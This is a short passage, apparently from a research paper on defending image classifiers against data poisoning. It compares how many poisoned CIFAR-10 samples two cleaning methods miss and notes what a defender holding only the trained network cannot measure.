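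The comparison between batches depends on how well the defender cleans the data, because any missed poison stays in both batches and can hide part of the attack's effect. SAGE missed at most 4% of the poisons in the CIFAR-10 tests without triggers, so it would give a cleaner baseline there than Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure, which left about 35% in place. A defender who has only the finished network can't make this comparison. They can measure accuracy and search for triggers, but they can't directly find out which labels the target's neighbours would have received without the poison.
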